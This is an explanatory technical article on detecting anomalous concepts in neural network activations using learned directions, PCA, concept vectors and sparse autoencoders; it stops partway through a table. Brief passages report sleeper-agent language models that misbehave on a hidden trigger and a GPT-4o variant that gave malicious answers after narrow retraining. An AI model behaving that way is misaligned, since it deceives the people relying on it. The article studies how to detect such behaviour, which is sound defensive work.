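# Detecting anomalous concepts in neural network activations with learned directions instead of single neurons

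## Neurons, directions and what counts as an anomaly

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a series of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers from the previous list. Training adjusts the network's weights until its outputs fit many examples. Because nobody writes the rules for these computations by hand, people have to find out afterwards what the numbers between input and output represent, which is what the field of interpretability tries to do.

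One practical use of interpretability is to find anomalies, such as an input unlike anything in the training data, a watermark that an image classifier has learned to treat as evidence for a class, or malicious tendencies that a language model acquired late in training. Researchers began by inspecting individual neurons. Many now use directions, which combine the activations of all the neurons in a layer using weights learned from data. This raises the questions of whether switching from neurons to directions changes which anomalies a detector finds, and whether it changes what a person can understand about them.

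### Reading a layer with two neurons

An image classifier for animal photographs might have a hidden layer of two units. For each photograph, the layer computes a pair of numbers, such as 0.8 and 0.3. This pair is the layer's activation for that photograph, and each coordinate is a neuron. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of neurons, and a language model computes a separate activation at every layer for every token (a word or piece of a word). In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, "neuron" usually means one hidden unit of an MLP, the block in each layer that processes each token separately.

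The activation is a point on graph paper, with the two neurons as the horizontal and vertical axes. A direction is an arrow from the origin at any angle. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes it as "a linear combination of neurons in a layer". Projecting an activation onto a direction means multiplying each neuron's value by the direction's entry for that neuron and adding the results. For the direction (0.6, 0.8), the photograph above gets 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.72. Reading the first neuron alone is the same as projecting onto (1, 0), so a neuron is a direction that lies along an axis.

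A basis is a set of directions that can together describe every activation. Rotating both axes of the graph by 45 degrees gives every point new coordinates without moving it. Researchers also use the word loosely for sets with more directions than the layer has dimensions. Sparse autoencoders, which are small auxiliary networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions, learn such sets.

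An MLP applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, for instance one that sets negative values to zero, and this gives the neuron axes a special role in the computation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, calls such axes a privileged basis. It contrasts this with the residual stream, the running sum through which a transformer's layers pass information to one another. No operation in the residual stream singles out the axes, and a concept may lie along any direction. Neurons are therefore a sensible first guess for concept directions in an MLP but a poor one in the residual stream.

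A concept usually means a property of inputs that a person can name, such as "dog" or "watermark". Barez and colleagues define it more broadly as a reusable unit of information, and stress that a network may hold concepts for which people have no words. This complicates anomaly detection, because the most anomalous concept in a network may have no name. The link between concepts and directions is a hypothesis that each concept corresponds to one direction, and that the projection onto this direction roughly measures how strongly the concept is present. Barez and colleagues find good support for this hypothesis in many cases and clear counterexamples in others, and treat it as a useful approximation.

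### Why single neurons mislead

The first reason to use directions instead of single neurons is that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. To check whether it was detecting some subtle feature that cats and cars share, they generated images that excite the neuron as strongly as possible. The images showed whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no common element. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) repeats two examples that Dreyer and colleagues found in another classifier, ResNet50, where one neuron responds to lipstick and wild boars and another to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks. In *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons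 with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025), Gupta and Kumar studied the same architecture and measured how far each neuron's strongest inputs fall into distinct, nameable groups. They found more of this splitting in the last block of layers than in the one before, which is inconvenient because one would expect to find the high-level concepts that people care about in late layers. One proposed cause of polysemanticity is superposition, in which a layer represents more concepts than it has dimensions.

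Directions can separate such a mixture. In *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023) collected the 100 images that most activated neuron 35 in a late layer of the classifier Inception V3, which were mainly of apples and sports scenes. They then grouped the images by the distance between their full 2,048-coordinate activations and averaged the activations within each group. This gave two directions. The images with the largest projections onto one showed apples, and those with the largest projections onto the other showed sports fields. Most of the neurons they examined in that layer were polysemantic to some degree.

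Polysemanticity makes neurons harder to understand, and it can also make anomalies harder to detect. Suppose a camera in an orchard has a reference set of apple images. A football pitch would give neuron 35 a high value, but so does every apple, so an alarm on that neuron would not go off.

Correlation between neurons is another reason, and it applies even when every neuron is perfectly clean. In the two-neuron classifier, one neuron might rise with the amount of fur in the picture and the other with how clearly it shows an animal's face. The two go together in ordinary animal photographs. In this example, both neurons are rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the reference data (the inputs taken as normal), and their correlation is 0.95. A photograph of a fur rug, which has plenty of fur but no face, gives the activation (1.5, −1.5).

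On either neuron the rug is 1.5 standard deviations from the mean. If the values follow a bell curve, more than one normal photograph in eight lies at least that far out on the fur neuron alone, so no sensible alarm would go off. Now project onto the direction (1, −1)/√2, which measures fur minus face:

- The variance of the reference data along this direction is ½ + ½ − 0.95 = 0.05, which makes the standard deviation about 0.224.
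- The projection of the rug is (1.5 + 1.5)/√2, or about 2.12.
- The rug therefore lies 2.12/0.224, or about 9.5, standard deviations out.

A close-up of a shaggy dog at (1.5, 1.5) is just as far out on each neuron, but it is an ordinary picture. Its projection onto fur minus face is zero, and along (1, 1)/√2, where the variance is 1.95, it is also only about 1.5 standard deviations out.

The gain depends on the correlation between the neurons. With correlation ρ, the variance along fur minus face is 1 − ρ, so the rug lies 2.12/√(1 − ρ) standard deviations out, which is 2.1 for uncorrelated neurons and 3 for a correlation of 0.5. Using directions doesn't help with anomalies that follow the usual correlation. An activation of (4, 4) is 4 standard deviations out on each neuron and about 4 along the diagonal. The low-variance directions that help most are also the most sensitive to errors in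 the estimated correlation. If the estimate is 0.95 but the true correlation is 0.90, the rug is 6.7 standard deviations out instead of 9.5.

"Fur without a face" is easy to understand only because both neurons in the example have a clear meaning. If both neurons were polysemantic, the arithmetic would be the same and the method would flag the anomaly just as strongly, but nobody could tell from the direction what had triggered it.

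### Three things that people call anomalous

In the rug example, an input is anomalous because of its activation. Finding such inputs requires a set of normal inputs and the activations that the same network computes for them. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) assumes that a defender receives a trained network, knows nothing about its training, and has a trusted set of examples on which the network behaves normally. The detectors in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) also use trusted prompts, modelling the distribution of activations on them, and one variant can use unlabelled test data as well.

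Many researchers who work on images study a slightly different question, whether an input is out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning that it comes from a different source than the reference data. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for OOD detectors, formally defines one source as OOD relative to another if some regions contain nearly all of its probability and practically none of the reference source's. For example, a car is OOD for a classifier of animals. An unusual activation is a response of the network to an input, and a detector uses that response as evidence about the input's source. This evidence can be misleading, because two sources with no images in common can still produce overlapping activations on a neuron, as cat faces and car fronts do.

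Researchers do not fully agree on what should count as out-of-distribution (OOD), either. Zhang and colleagues treat a blurry photograph of a dog as in-distribution because "dog" is still the right label, so in their broader test a good detector should not flag it. By contrast, *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, 2026) counts artificially corrupted photographs of familiar objects as OOD and rewards a detector for flagging them.

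"Anomalous" can also describe a part of the network: a neuron or direction that has learned a concept irrelevant to the task, such as a watermark. Such a unit is compared with the others in its layer. *DORA* (Bykov, Deb and colleagues, 2022) collects the inputs that excite each unit most, records how the rest of the layer responds to them, and looks for units whose pattern differs from the others'. The inputs may be real images or synthetic ones that an optimiser produces from the network itself. Real images can mislead if they lack the concept the unit has learned. For example, one unit in the image model CLIP responds to *Star Wars*, but the standard photograph collection, ImageNet, has no *Star Wars* pictures, and the unit's top ImageNet images suggest something else. Bykov and colleagues also found that some outliers had learned unusual concepts that the task does need, so a person still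 has to judge what the task requires.

A search for unusual inputs can easily miss this kind of fault. If a tenth of the reference photographs carry a watermark, a watermarked photograph is not unusual, even if the network relies heavily on the watermark.

A concept can also be called anomalous if it appears or grows when a model is trained further. The test is then to compare the model with its earlier version on a fixed set of prompts. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that had been trained further on bad advice in narrow fields and then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. They described the activations of the original and retrained models with one sparse autoencoder, which had 2.1 million learned directions, and ranked the directions by how much their average activation had risen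 on the same 44 prompts. They kept 1,000 for closer tests, including one they named "toxic persona". The prompts might draw out bad behaviour, so the method requires some idea of what to look for. It can also raise false alarms. Barez and colleagues point out that directions may rotate during further training, and that current methods of this type cannot tell a rotated concept from a new one.

### Measuring detection

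A detector of unusual inputs gives each input a score, and inputs are then flagged by comparing their scores with a chosen threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the scores separate anomalies from normal inputs without choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a random anomaly gets a higher anomaly score than a random normal input, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If three anomalies score 9, 4 and 2 and two normal inputs score 3 and 1, the anomaly scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark, uses the opposite convention, with higher scores for normal inputs.

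FPR95 is the share of anomalies that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of normal inputs, so lower is better. The name stands for "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate". Normal inputs are the positives here, as in *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) and the work of Karmacharya and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues treat anomalies as the positives. This choice doesn't affect AUROC, but it does change FPR95, which under their convention would be the share of normal inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of anomalies.

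Neither measure accounts for how rare anomalies are. The FPR95 threshold is set so that the detector rejects one normal input in twenty. A service that handles a million normal inputs a day would get fifty thousand false alarms daily, even if the detector missed no anomalies.

Results also depend heavily on which anomalies the test contains. Anomalies that resemble the reference data are called near-OOD, and the rest are called far-OOD. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small pictures in ten classes, such as birds and trucks. Zhang and colleagues count pictures of other objects as near-OOD for this dataset, and digits, textures and scenery as far-OOD. They found no clear way to draw the line by meaning for the thousand classes of ImageNet, so they drew it by how well existing detectors performed. Near-OOD inputs are therefore harder to detect on ImageNet partly by definition, but the gap is still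 large. The detector of Karmacharya and colleagues, applied to a vision transformer, separates ImageNet photographs from handwritten digits with an AUROC of 0.986. On SSB-Hard, a near-OOD set of photographs from other categories, its AUROC is 0.726, and it accepts 84% of those photographs as normal at the 95% threshold.

### Detection without understanding

All these numbers concern detection, and understanding needs a different standard. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) proposes that a good explanation of a unit, whether a neuron or a direction, describes which inputs activate it strongly and which do not. A detector does not need such an explanation. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) suggests that monitors could flag a model that acts for abnormal reasons even when nobody can describe those reasons satisfactorily.

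"Sleeper agents" are language models trained to misbehave only when a trigger appears in the prompt. Barez and colleagues describe how MacDiarmid and colleagues built a detector for them from prompts in which the model answers yes or no to a question, such as whether it is doing something dangerous. They subtracted the average activation for "no" from the average for "yes" and projected new activations onto the difference. The detector recognised triggered inputs with an AUROC above 0.99, and the question and answer did not have to concern the behaviour that the trigger sets off. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that triggered and untriggered activations lie so far apart that many directions separate them. A near-perfect score on such a test is therefore good evidence that an anomaly is present, but very weak evidence that the direction represents the concept it is labelled with.

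## How directions are learned and turned into an anomaly score

The sleeper-agent detector scored each input by its projection onto a single direction. Most detectors use many directions, so they need a rule for combining the projections into one number. The choice of rule is largely independent of the choice of directions. Mahalanobis distance, for example, can be computed on raw neurons, principal components or the latents of a sparse autoencoder. When one detector beats another, the cause may therefore be its scoring rule and not its directions.

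Methods for learning directions also differ in the labels they need. A method that requires labeled examples of a concept can't find concepts its user hasn't thought of.

### Principal components and singular vectors

Let x₁, …, xₙ be the activations for n reference inputs, each with d neurons. Principal component analysis (PCA) starts from their mean μ and their covariance matrix

Σ = (1/n) ∑ᵢ (xᵢ − μ)(xᵢ − μ)ᵀ,

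whose entries measure how far each pair of neurons varies together. The first principal component, v₁, is the unit vector along which the reference activations vary most. The next, v₂, has the largest variance of all directions at right angles to v₁, and so on up to the last one. These vectors are the eigenvectors of Σ, and the variance along vᵢ is the eigenvalue λᵢ. In the fur-and-face example, v₁ is (1, 1)/√2 with λ₁ = 1.95, and v₂ is (1, −1)/√2 with λ₂ = 0.05. PCA would have found "fur minus face" without anybody asking for it.

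Singular value decomposition (SVD) factors a matrix Φ, whose columns are the activations, into Φ = USVᵀ, where S is diagonal and the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors. Subtracting μ from every activation first makes the columns of U the principal components. Without this step, the first column of U tends to point towards the average activation.

Graziani, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Discovery and Dataset Exploration with Singular Value Decomposition*, applied SVD to a late layer of the image classifier Inception V3, using one in every hundred ImageNet training images. A direction with high variance may have no effect on the network's output, so they re-ranked the singular vectors using gradients. For each image, they computed the gradient, which measures how much a class score changes when each neuron changes slightly. They projected the gradient and the activation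 onto each singular vector, multiplied the two projections, and averaged the product over the images. People then looked at the images with the largest projections to decide what each top-ranked vector represents.

They also used the vectors to search for odd images, flagging some of those whose projections fell outside the middle half of the training values. These included a drawing, a very low-resolution picture, and a photograph of both a shovel and a lawn mower, for which two labels are correct. The classifier was right on 90% of the flagged training images and 93% of the others. It was right on 92% of the images flagged with a random neuron or a random direction, so the learned directions were only slightly better at finding difficult images. On 1,000 validation images, accuracy was 73% for the 22% that the method flagged and 78% for the rest. With about 220 flagged images, that gap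 is roughly one and a half standard errors, so it could easily be due to chance.

PCA and SVD need no concept labels and can find concepts that nobody has named. However, Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025) point out in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* that the directions have to be orthogonal and cannot include a concept that does not affect the variance. If a network represents "dog" and "grass" along directions 60 degrees apart, PCA cannot return both. It also cannot return more directions than the layer has neurons, which is too few under superposition. Non-negative matrix factorisation does not require orthogonal directions, but it does not allow negative amounts of any direction and requires solving an optimisation problem for every new input.

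Rare concepts rank low when directions are ordered by variance. A concept that adds 3 units along some direction in half of all photographs contributes a variance of 9 × ½ × ½ = 2.25. If it occurs in one photograph in a thousand, it contributes about 0.009, and someone who inspects only the top few components will miss it. A detector can still benefit from low-variance directions, because a large projection is most surprising where the reference data hardly vary.

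### Concept vectors

With a concept vector, a person names the concept first. They might choose "adhesive bandage" in photographs of skin lesions, collect photographs with and without one, and look for a direction that separates the two groups. Kim and colleagues introduced this method in 2018. The usual choice of direction is the weight vector w of a linear classifier, which computes w·x + b and answers "bandage" if the result is positive. One way to fit it is ridge regression, which chooses w and b to minimise

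∑ᵢ (tᵢ − w·xᵢ − b)² + γ‖w‖²,

where tᵢ is 1 for photographs with a bandage and −1 for the others, and γ sets the penalty on large weights.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Neural Space*, show that w can point away from the direction in which the concept moves the activations. Two neurons are enough to see why. Suppose neuron 1 rises with the presence of a bandage and with the brightness of the photograph, while neuron 2 rises with brightness only. A photograph with bandage strength α and brightness β then has the activation

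x = α(1, 0) + β(1, 1) = (α + β, β).

A bandage moves the activation along (1, 0), but the best classifier has weights proportional to (1, −1), because (α + β) − β = α recovers the bandage strength exactly. Neuron 2 has a negative weight even though a bandage never affects it, because its only use is to subtract the brightness.

The classifier's direction is far better for detection. Let α be 0 or 1, and let β be normally distributed with standard deviation 1. Neuron 1 alone separates the two groups with an AUROC of only 0.76, while projecting onto (1, −1) separates them perfectly. But someone who read the weights as a description of the concept would wrongly conclude that bandages suppress neuron 2.

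Pahde and colleagues' correction turns the regression round and predicts the activation from the label. It finds the vector h, which they call a pattern, that minimises ∑ᵢ ‖xᵢ − tᵢh − b‖², where b is now a vector. The solution is

h = cov(x, t) / var(t).

If the labels are 0 and 1 and a share p of the photographs contain the concept, the covariance is p(1 − p) times the difference between the two group means, and the variance of the labels is p(1 − p). The pattern is the covariance divided by this variance, so it equals the average activation with the concept minus the average without it. In the example, the pattern is (1, 0), because variation in brightness that is independent of the label averages out.

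The pattern also scales correctly when the units change. Multiplying a neuron's values by ten multiplies both the pattern's entry for that neuron and the real effect of the concept by ten, but it divides the corresponding weight in an unpenalised logistic regression by ten. However, the correction depends on well-chosen examples. If photographs with bandages are also brighter by 0.5 on average, the difference of means is (1.5, 0.5), and the concept vector includes brightness again.

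To test this on real networks, Pahde and colleagues inserted a timestamp into skin-lesion photographs, brightened some X-rays of hands, and generated artificial birds whose parts they could change. Because they had each image with and without the concept, they could measure how the concept changed the activations. In all 13 convolutional layers of the classifier VGG16, the patterns aligned better with this change than the weight vectors of support vector machines, a common type of linear classifier, did. The weight vectors were better at separating images with the concept from those without it.

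They then retrained the network to stop using the inserted timestamp by penalising its sensitivity along the chosen direction. On a test set where every image carried the timestamp, VGG16's accuracy was 28% before the correction, 36% after correction with the classifier's weight vector and 69% after correction with the pattern. For ResNet50, the figures were 51%, 68% and 71%, so the pattern's advantage over the weight vector varies a lot between networks.

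Doumanoglou and colleagues call the direction in which a concept moves activations its *encoding direction* and the direction onto which one projects to measure the concept its *decoding direction*. For x = αs + βd, where s is the encoding direction and d a distractor such as brightness, the projection onto w is

w·x = α(w·s) + β(w·d).

This equals α if w·s = 1 and w·d = 0. In the bandage example, s is (1, 0), d is (1, 1) and w is (1, −1). A detector needs w rather than s, which shows what the concept does to the network.

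If only w is known, one can estimate s as cov(x, z)/var(z), where z = w·x. This estimate assumes that the amounts of different concepts vary independently, which is often false. For example, an image patch that shows a car usually doesn't show a tree, so the two are anticorrelated. Doumanoglou and colleagues therefore compute the estimate only on patches where their detector finds the concept.

A standard concept vector, whether it is a weight vector or a difference of means, needs labelled examples, so it can only represent a concept that somebody has already named. Doumanoglou and colleagues train a set of linear detectors together without labels, using a penalty that encourages each image patch to activate only a few of them. People can then name each detector's concept by looking at the patches that activate it.

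### Clustering the inputs that excite a neuron

The apple and sports-field directions that O'Mahony and colleagues extracted from neuron 35 also came without labels. They took the images that activated the neuron most strongly and chose the number of clusters by repeatedly merging the closest groups of activations until the remaining groups were further apart than a set threshold. They then used k-means, which assigns each activation to the nearest cluster centre, with that number of clusters, and removed outliers and clusters of fewer than five images. Each cluster's concept vector is its average activation m scaled to unit length, m/‖m‖.

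The threshold determines how finely the method divides concepts. Neuron 1 in the same layer responds to underwater scenes. At the chosen threshold, the method gave one direction for scuba divers and another for general underwater scenes such as coral. At a higher threshold, the two merged. Both divisions are valid, but a detector for unexpected divers would work much better with the finer one.

Removing small clusters is a more serious problem for anomaly detection. It makes the averages cleaner, but it also removes the rare concepts that an anomaly search is meant to find. For example, neuron 35 also responded to a net-like pattern, which dominated three of the 100 images, and the method discarded that cluster because it was too small. Only 52 of the images remained by the end. One could keep the small clusters for a person to inspect, though many would be meaningless.

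The method can find a concept nobody named, as long as some neuron responds strongly to it. If a concept is spread over hundreds of neurons, images of it may never rank among the top 100 for any of them. The method also doesn't subtract the dataset's average activation, so each vector includes whatever apples or sports fields have in common with every other photograph.

### Sparse autoencoders

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through an intermediate code. If the code has fewer dimensions than the input, the network must compress the input, and with a linear encoder and decoder the best solution is PCA. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) usually has a code with many more dimensions than the input but allows only a few of them to be non-zero at a time. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) explain this design in *Position* by the fact that a whole dataset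 may span a great many concepts, but a single sentence or image contains very few.

Researchers used sparse codes on images long before they applied them to language models. *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2013) kept only the k largest values in the code and tested the method on small pictures of digits and objects. A decade later, Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* used a sparse autoencoder to split a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model into more than 4,000 directions. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) trained one with 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations.

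An SAE with m latents computes its code z and its reconstruction x̂ in two steps:

- Encoder: z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)
- Decoder: x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

Here ReLU sets negative values to zero, and b_pre and b_enc are learned offsets. The encoder projects the activation onto the directions given by the rows of W_enc. Each column of W_dec is the decoder direction of one latent, so the reconstruction is a sum of these directions weighted by the code. Doumanoglou and colleagues use the names the other way round. A row of the SAE's *encoder* corresponds to what they call a decoding direction, and a column of its *decoder* corresponds to an encoding direction.

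Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, forced the two directions to be equal, partly to avoid deciding which of them represents the concept. They found that this did no harm on the residual stream but sometimes worsened results on MLP activations. The bandage example suggests a reason to keep the directions separate. When concepts overlap, the direction that best measures one concept differs from the direction in which that concept moves the activation.

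Training adjusts the weights to minimise a loss over many activations. In the L1 version the loss for one activation is

‖x − x̂‖² + γ‖z‖₁,

where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the latents' values and γ sets the price of using them. Cunningham and colleagues fix the length of the decoder directions at 1. Otherwise the SAE could avoid the penalty by making the directions longer and the latents smaller.

The L1 penalty also makes the active latents too small. For a single latent with value z and an activation that extends a distance a along its decoder direction, the loss is (a − z)² + γz. This is smallest at z = a − γ/2, so the latent falls short by γ/2. If a is less than γ/2, the latent stays at zero. A faint anomalous concept could therefore be missing from the code and appear only in the reconstruction error. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and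 colleagues, 2024) reduces this shrinkage with an encoder that computes separately which latents are active and how large they are, and applies the penalty only to the first computation.

The top-k version needs no penalty, so its loss is only ‖x − x̂‖². Its encoder computes a value for every latent, keeps the k largest and sets the others to zero. *Beyond the Hard Budget* and some other works also apply a ReLU, but Gao and colleagues found that this made no visible difference to training, because the k largest values are almost always positive. A fixed k makes SAEs easier to compare, but it also gives a blank wall and a crowded street the same number of active latents, which affects scores that count active latents.

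Large SAEs can waste much of their capacity on dead latents, which stop activating entirely during training. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents were dead without countermeasures. They reduced this to 7% in their largest SAE by starting the encoder as a copy of the decoder and adding a loss term that trains dead latents to explain part of the remaining error.

SAEs need no labels and can find concepts that nobody named beforehand, although a second training run may produce different directions. Somebody still has to work out what each latent represents, usually by having a language model describe the inputs that activate it most. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are good for discovering unknown concepts, but that simpler methods tend to do better when the concept is already known. They cite a comparison by Kantamneni and colleagues on 113 text-classification tasks, where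 classifiers trained on SAE latents did not outperform classifiers trained directly on the activations. They attribute this to the information an SAE loses in reconstruction, but note that some newer results are more favourable to SAEs.

An SAE can only learn concepts that occur often enough in its own training data, which need not be the reference data. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, for instance, uses SAEs made for the original language models, which were later trained to behave oddly. Such an SAE may have no latent for whatever the later training added.

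### Distance from the reference data

The most common score is the Mahalanobis distance,

D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).

The squared Mahalanobis distance is the sum of (vᵢ·(x − μ))²/λᵢ over all principal components. Each term is the square of the number of standard deviations between the activation and the mean along one component. The fur rug's activation differs from the mean only along the fur-minus-face direction, where it is 9.5 standard deviations away, so its Mahalanobis distance is 9.5.

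Computing the score requires examples of normal inputs but not of anomalies. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) applies the score to the outputs of linear probes, classifiers fitted to each layer's activations. Training the probes requires labels for the concept they measure, but computing the distance then requires only trusted examples. This method can be used to check known concepts for anomalous values.

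The full covariance matrix has d² entries. With fewer reference inputs than neurons, it has no inverse, and one has to add a small constant to its diagonal or reduce the number of directions first. For an SAE with 32,768 latents, the matrix has more than 500 million distinct entries. The diagonal version treats the coordinates as independent and needs only one variance for each:

D_diag(x) = √(∑ⱼ (xⱼ − μⱼ)²/σⱼ²).

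*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* uses this distance measure for SAE latents. Applied to the two neurons of the animal classifier, it gives the rug a distance of 2.1, the same as the shaggy dog at (1.5, 1.5), because it cannot detect an unusual combination of two coordinates that are each ordinary alone.

Another version in the same work keeps only the top principal components. This makes the covariance easier to estimate, but in the rug example the top component is (1, 1)/√2, and the rug's distance along it is zero. Shin and Kim (2026), in *Don't Replace, Complement*, choose the directions differently, measuring the distance among the decoder directions of latents typical of the predicted class.

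Mahalanobis distance also assumes that the reference data form a single cloud. Suppose the orchard camera takes pictures by day and by night, and the two groups lie near −5 and 5 along some direction. The mean is then near 0, so a new picture that lands at the mean gets the lowest possible distance along this direction, even though no reference picture lies there.

The local outlier factor, which Breunig and colleagues defined in 2000, avoids the problem by comparing an activation with its neighbours:

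1. Find the k reference activations nearest to x.
2. For each neighbour o, take the distance from x to o, or the distance from o to its own k-th neighbour if that is larger.
3. Average these distances. The local density at x is 1 divided by the average.
4. Divide the average density of the neighbours by the density at x.

A score near 1 means that the region around x is about as crowded as the regions around its neighbours. If the neighbours are typically 1 unit from their own neighbours and x is 3 units from all of them, the score is about 3. The picture at 0 would get a very high score. However, the detector has to store every reference activation, and the score depends on k. This method also needs only normal examples, and it can flag an input even if no one has named the concept behind it.

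### What the directions leave unexplained

Another family of scores measures the part of an activation that the learned directions cannot reproduce. With the top m principal components, the reconstruction is μ plus the projections of x − μ onto those components, and the score is the length of the remainder:

R(x) = ‖(x − μ) − ∑ᵢ₌₁ᵐ (vᵢ·(x − μ))vᵢ‖.

Keeping only the direction (1, 1)/√2 in the rug example leaves a remainder of 2.12 for the rug and none for the shaggy dog. ViM, a detector that Shin and Kim use for comparison, is based on this kind of remainder. Unlike Mahalanobis distance, R(x) does not divide by the spread of the reference data, so a remainder of 2.12 suggests an anomaly only if normal inputs usually have much smaller remainders, as they do here.

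For an SAE, the equivalent score is the reconstruction error, ‖x − x̂‖. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) expect unfamiliar inputs to produce a large reconstruction error, many active latents, or both, and they combine the two in an "energy score". They use L1 SAEs and exclude top-k SAEs because the number of active latents is informative only if it can vary.

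A large remainder helps detect an anomaly but does little to explain it, because the learned directions, and so the latents' names, cannot describe it. One could project many such remainders onto their principal components to look for a common direction, but a person would have to interpret that direction from scratch.

### Unusual codes

Other scores use the SAE's code itself. One of them in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* counts the active latents that were never active on the reference data:

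N(x) = the number of latents j with zⱼ(x) > 0 and zⱼ = 0 for every reference input.

This score is the easiest to explain to a person, because one can look up the inputs that most strongly activate each counted latent. However, it depends heavily on the amount of reference data. A latent that is active on one normal input in 10,000 has about a 90% chance of never appearing among 1,000 reference inputs. If the SAE has 10,000 such latents, an ordinary new input will activate 0.9 "never seen" latents on average. The score also counts a latent that is barely above zero as much as a very active one.

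One can also compare the whole code with an average code z̄ from the reference data, using the cosine similarity

C(x) = z·z̄ / (‖z‖ ‖z̄‖).

For codes without negative values, this similarity ranges from 0, when the two have no active latents in common, to 1, when they have the same proportions. Low values indicate an anomaly. Karmacharya and colleagues' detector, SAID, stores one average code per class and layer. A single image's code makes a poor template because even two images of the same class can share very few active latents. The average covers many more of the latents that are normal for the class, but no single image matches it perfectly.

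None of these scores needs labels for the anomalous concept, though SAID uses the class labels of its training images. All of them need reference data that contain only normal examples.

### One activation through a small autoencoder

Suppose a layer has three neurons and a top-k SAE has four latents, of which it keeps two. To keep the arithmetic short, the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder and there are no offsets. The photograph to be checked shows a furry animal from behind, with a watermark across it, and its activation is x = (3.0, 1.6, 1.3). The encoder projects this onto each of the four directions:

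| Latent | Direction | Projection | Value in the code |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Fur | (1, 0, 0) | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Face | (0, 1, 0) | 1.6 | 0 |
| Grass | (0, 0, 1) | 1.3 | 0 |
| Watermark | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The watermark's projection is 0.6 × 1.6 + 0.8 × 1.3 = 2.0. Fur and watermark have the two largest values, so the code is z = (3, 0, 0, 2). The decoder adds up the corresponding directions:

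x̂ = 3(1, 0, 0) + 2(0, 0.6, 0.8) = (3.0, 1.2, 1.6).

The reconstruction error is the length of (0, 0.4, −0.3), which is 0.5. If reference photographs typically have an error of about 0.5, this score gives no reason to flag the picture.

For the similarity score, suppose the average code of the reference photographs is z̄ = (2, 2, 1, 0), with the watermark latent never active. Then z·z̄ = 6, ‖z‖ = √13 and ‖z̄‖ = 3, so the cosine similarity is 6/(3√13), or about 0.55. An ordinary photograph with the code (3, 2, 0, 0) would score 0.92. The watermarked picture is clearly unusual by this measure, and the latent responsible is the one labelled as the watermark.

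The SAE must have seen watermarks in training to have learned that latent. If it had been trained only on the reference photographs, it might have had just the other three latents. The same activation would then have (3, 1.6, 0) as both its code and its reconstruction. The reconstruction error would rise to 1.3, more than twice the usual value, and the similarity to the average code would rise to 0.90, close to that of an ordinary photograph. The anomaly would therefore be visible in the error but not in the code. Someone who looked to the active latents for an explanation would conclude that the picture shows fur and a face, although the animal has its back to the camera and the value for "face" comes mostly from the watermark.

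## What mathematics says about the choice of basis

The small autoencoder missed the watermark because its code omitted part of the activation. Many changes of basis preserve all the information in the activation, and these do not change the most common anomaly score.

### Scores that change with the basis

Suppose someone replaces the neuron values x with new coordinates y = Ax. Each row of A is a direction, and A is invertible, so one can always get x back from y. The mean of the reference data becomes Aμ, and the covariance matrix becomes

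(1/n) ∑ᵢ (Axᵢ − Aμ)(Axᵢ − Aμ)ᵀ = AΣAᵀ.

The squared Mahalanobis distance in the new coordinates is then

(Ax − Aμ)ᵀ (AΣAᵀ)⁻¹ (Ax − Aμ) = (x − μ)ᵀ Aᵀ(Aᵀ)⁻¹ Σ⁻¹ A⁻¹A (x − μ) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ),

which is the old one. The new directions don't have to be perpendicular or equally long.

Euclidean distance is less robust to a change of basis. If v is the difference between two activations, its squared length in the new coordinates is vᵀAᵀAv. This equals vᵀv for every v only if AᵀA is the identity matrix, meaning A is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. Preserving dot products requires the same condition. So does preserving cosine similarity, except that every coordinate can also be multiplied by the same nonzero number.

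The table describes the fur rug at (1.5, −1.5) and the shaggy dog at (1.5, 1.5) in three bases: the two neurons, the pair "fur" and "fur minus face" (which are not perpendicular), and the principal components. Each cell lists the rug's number first, then the dog's.

| Score | Neurons | Fur, fur minus face | Principal components |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
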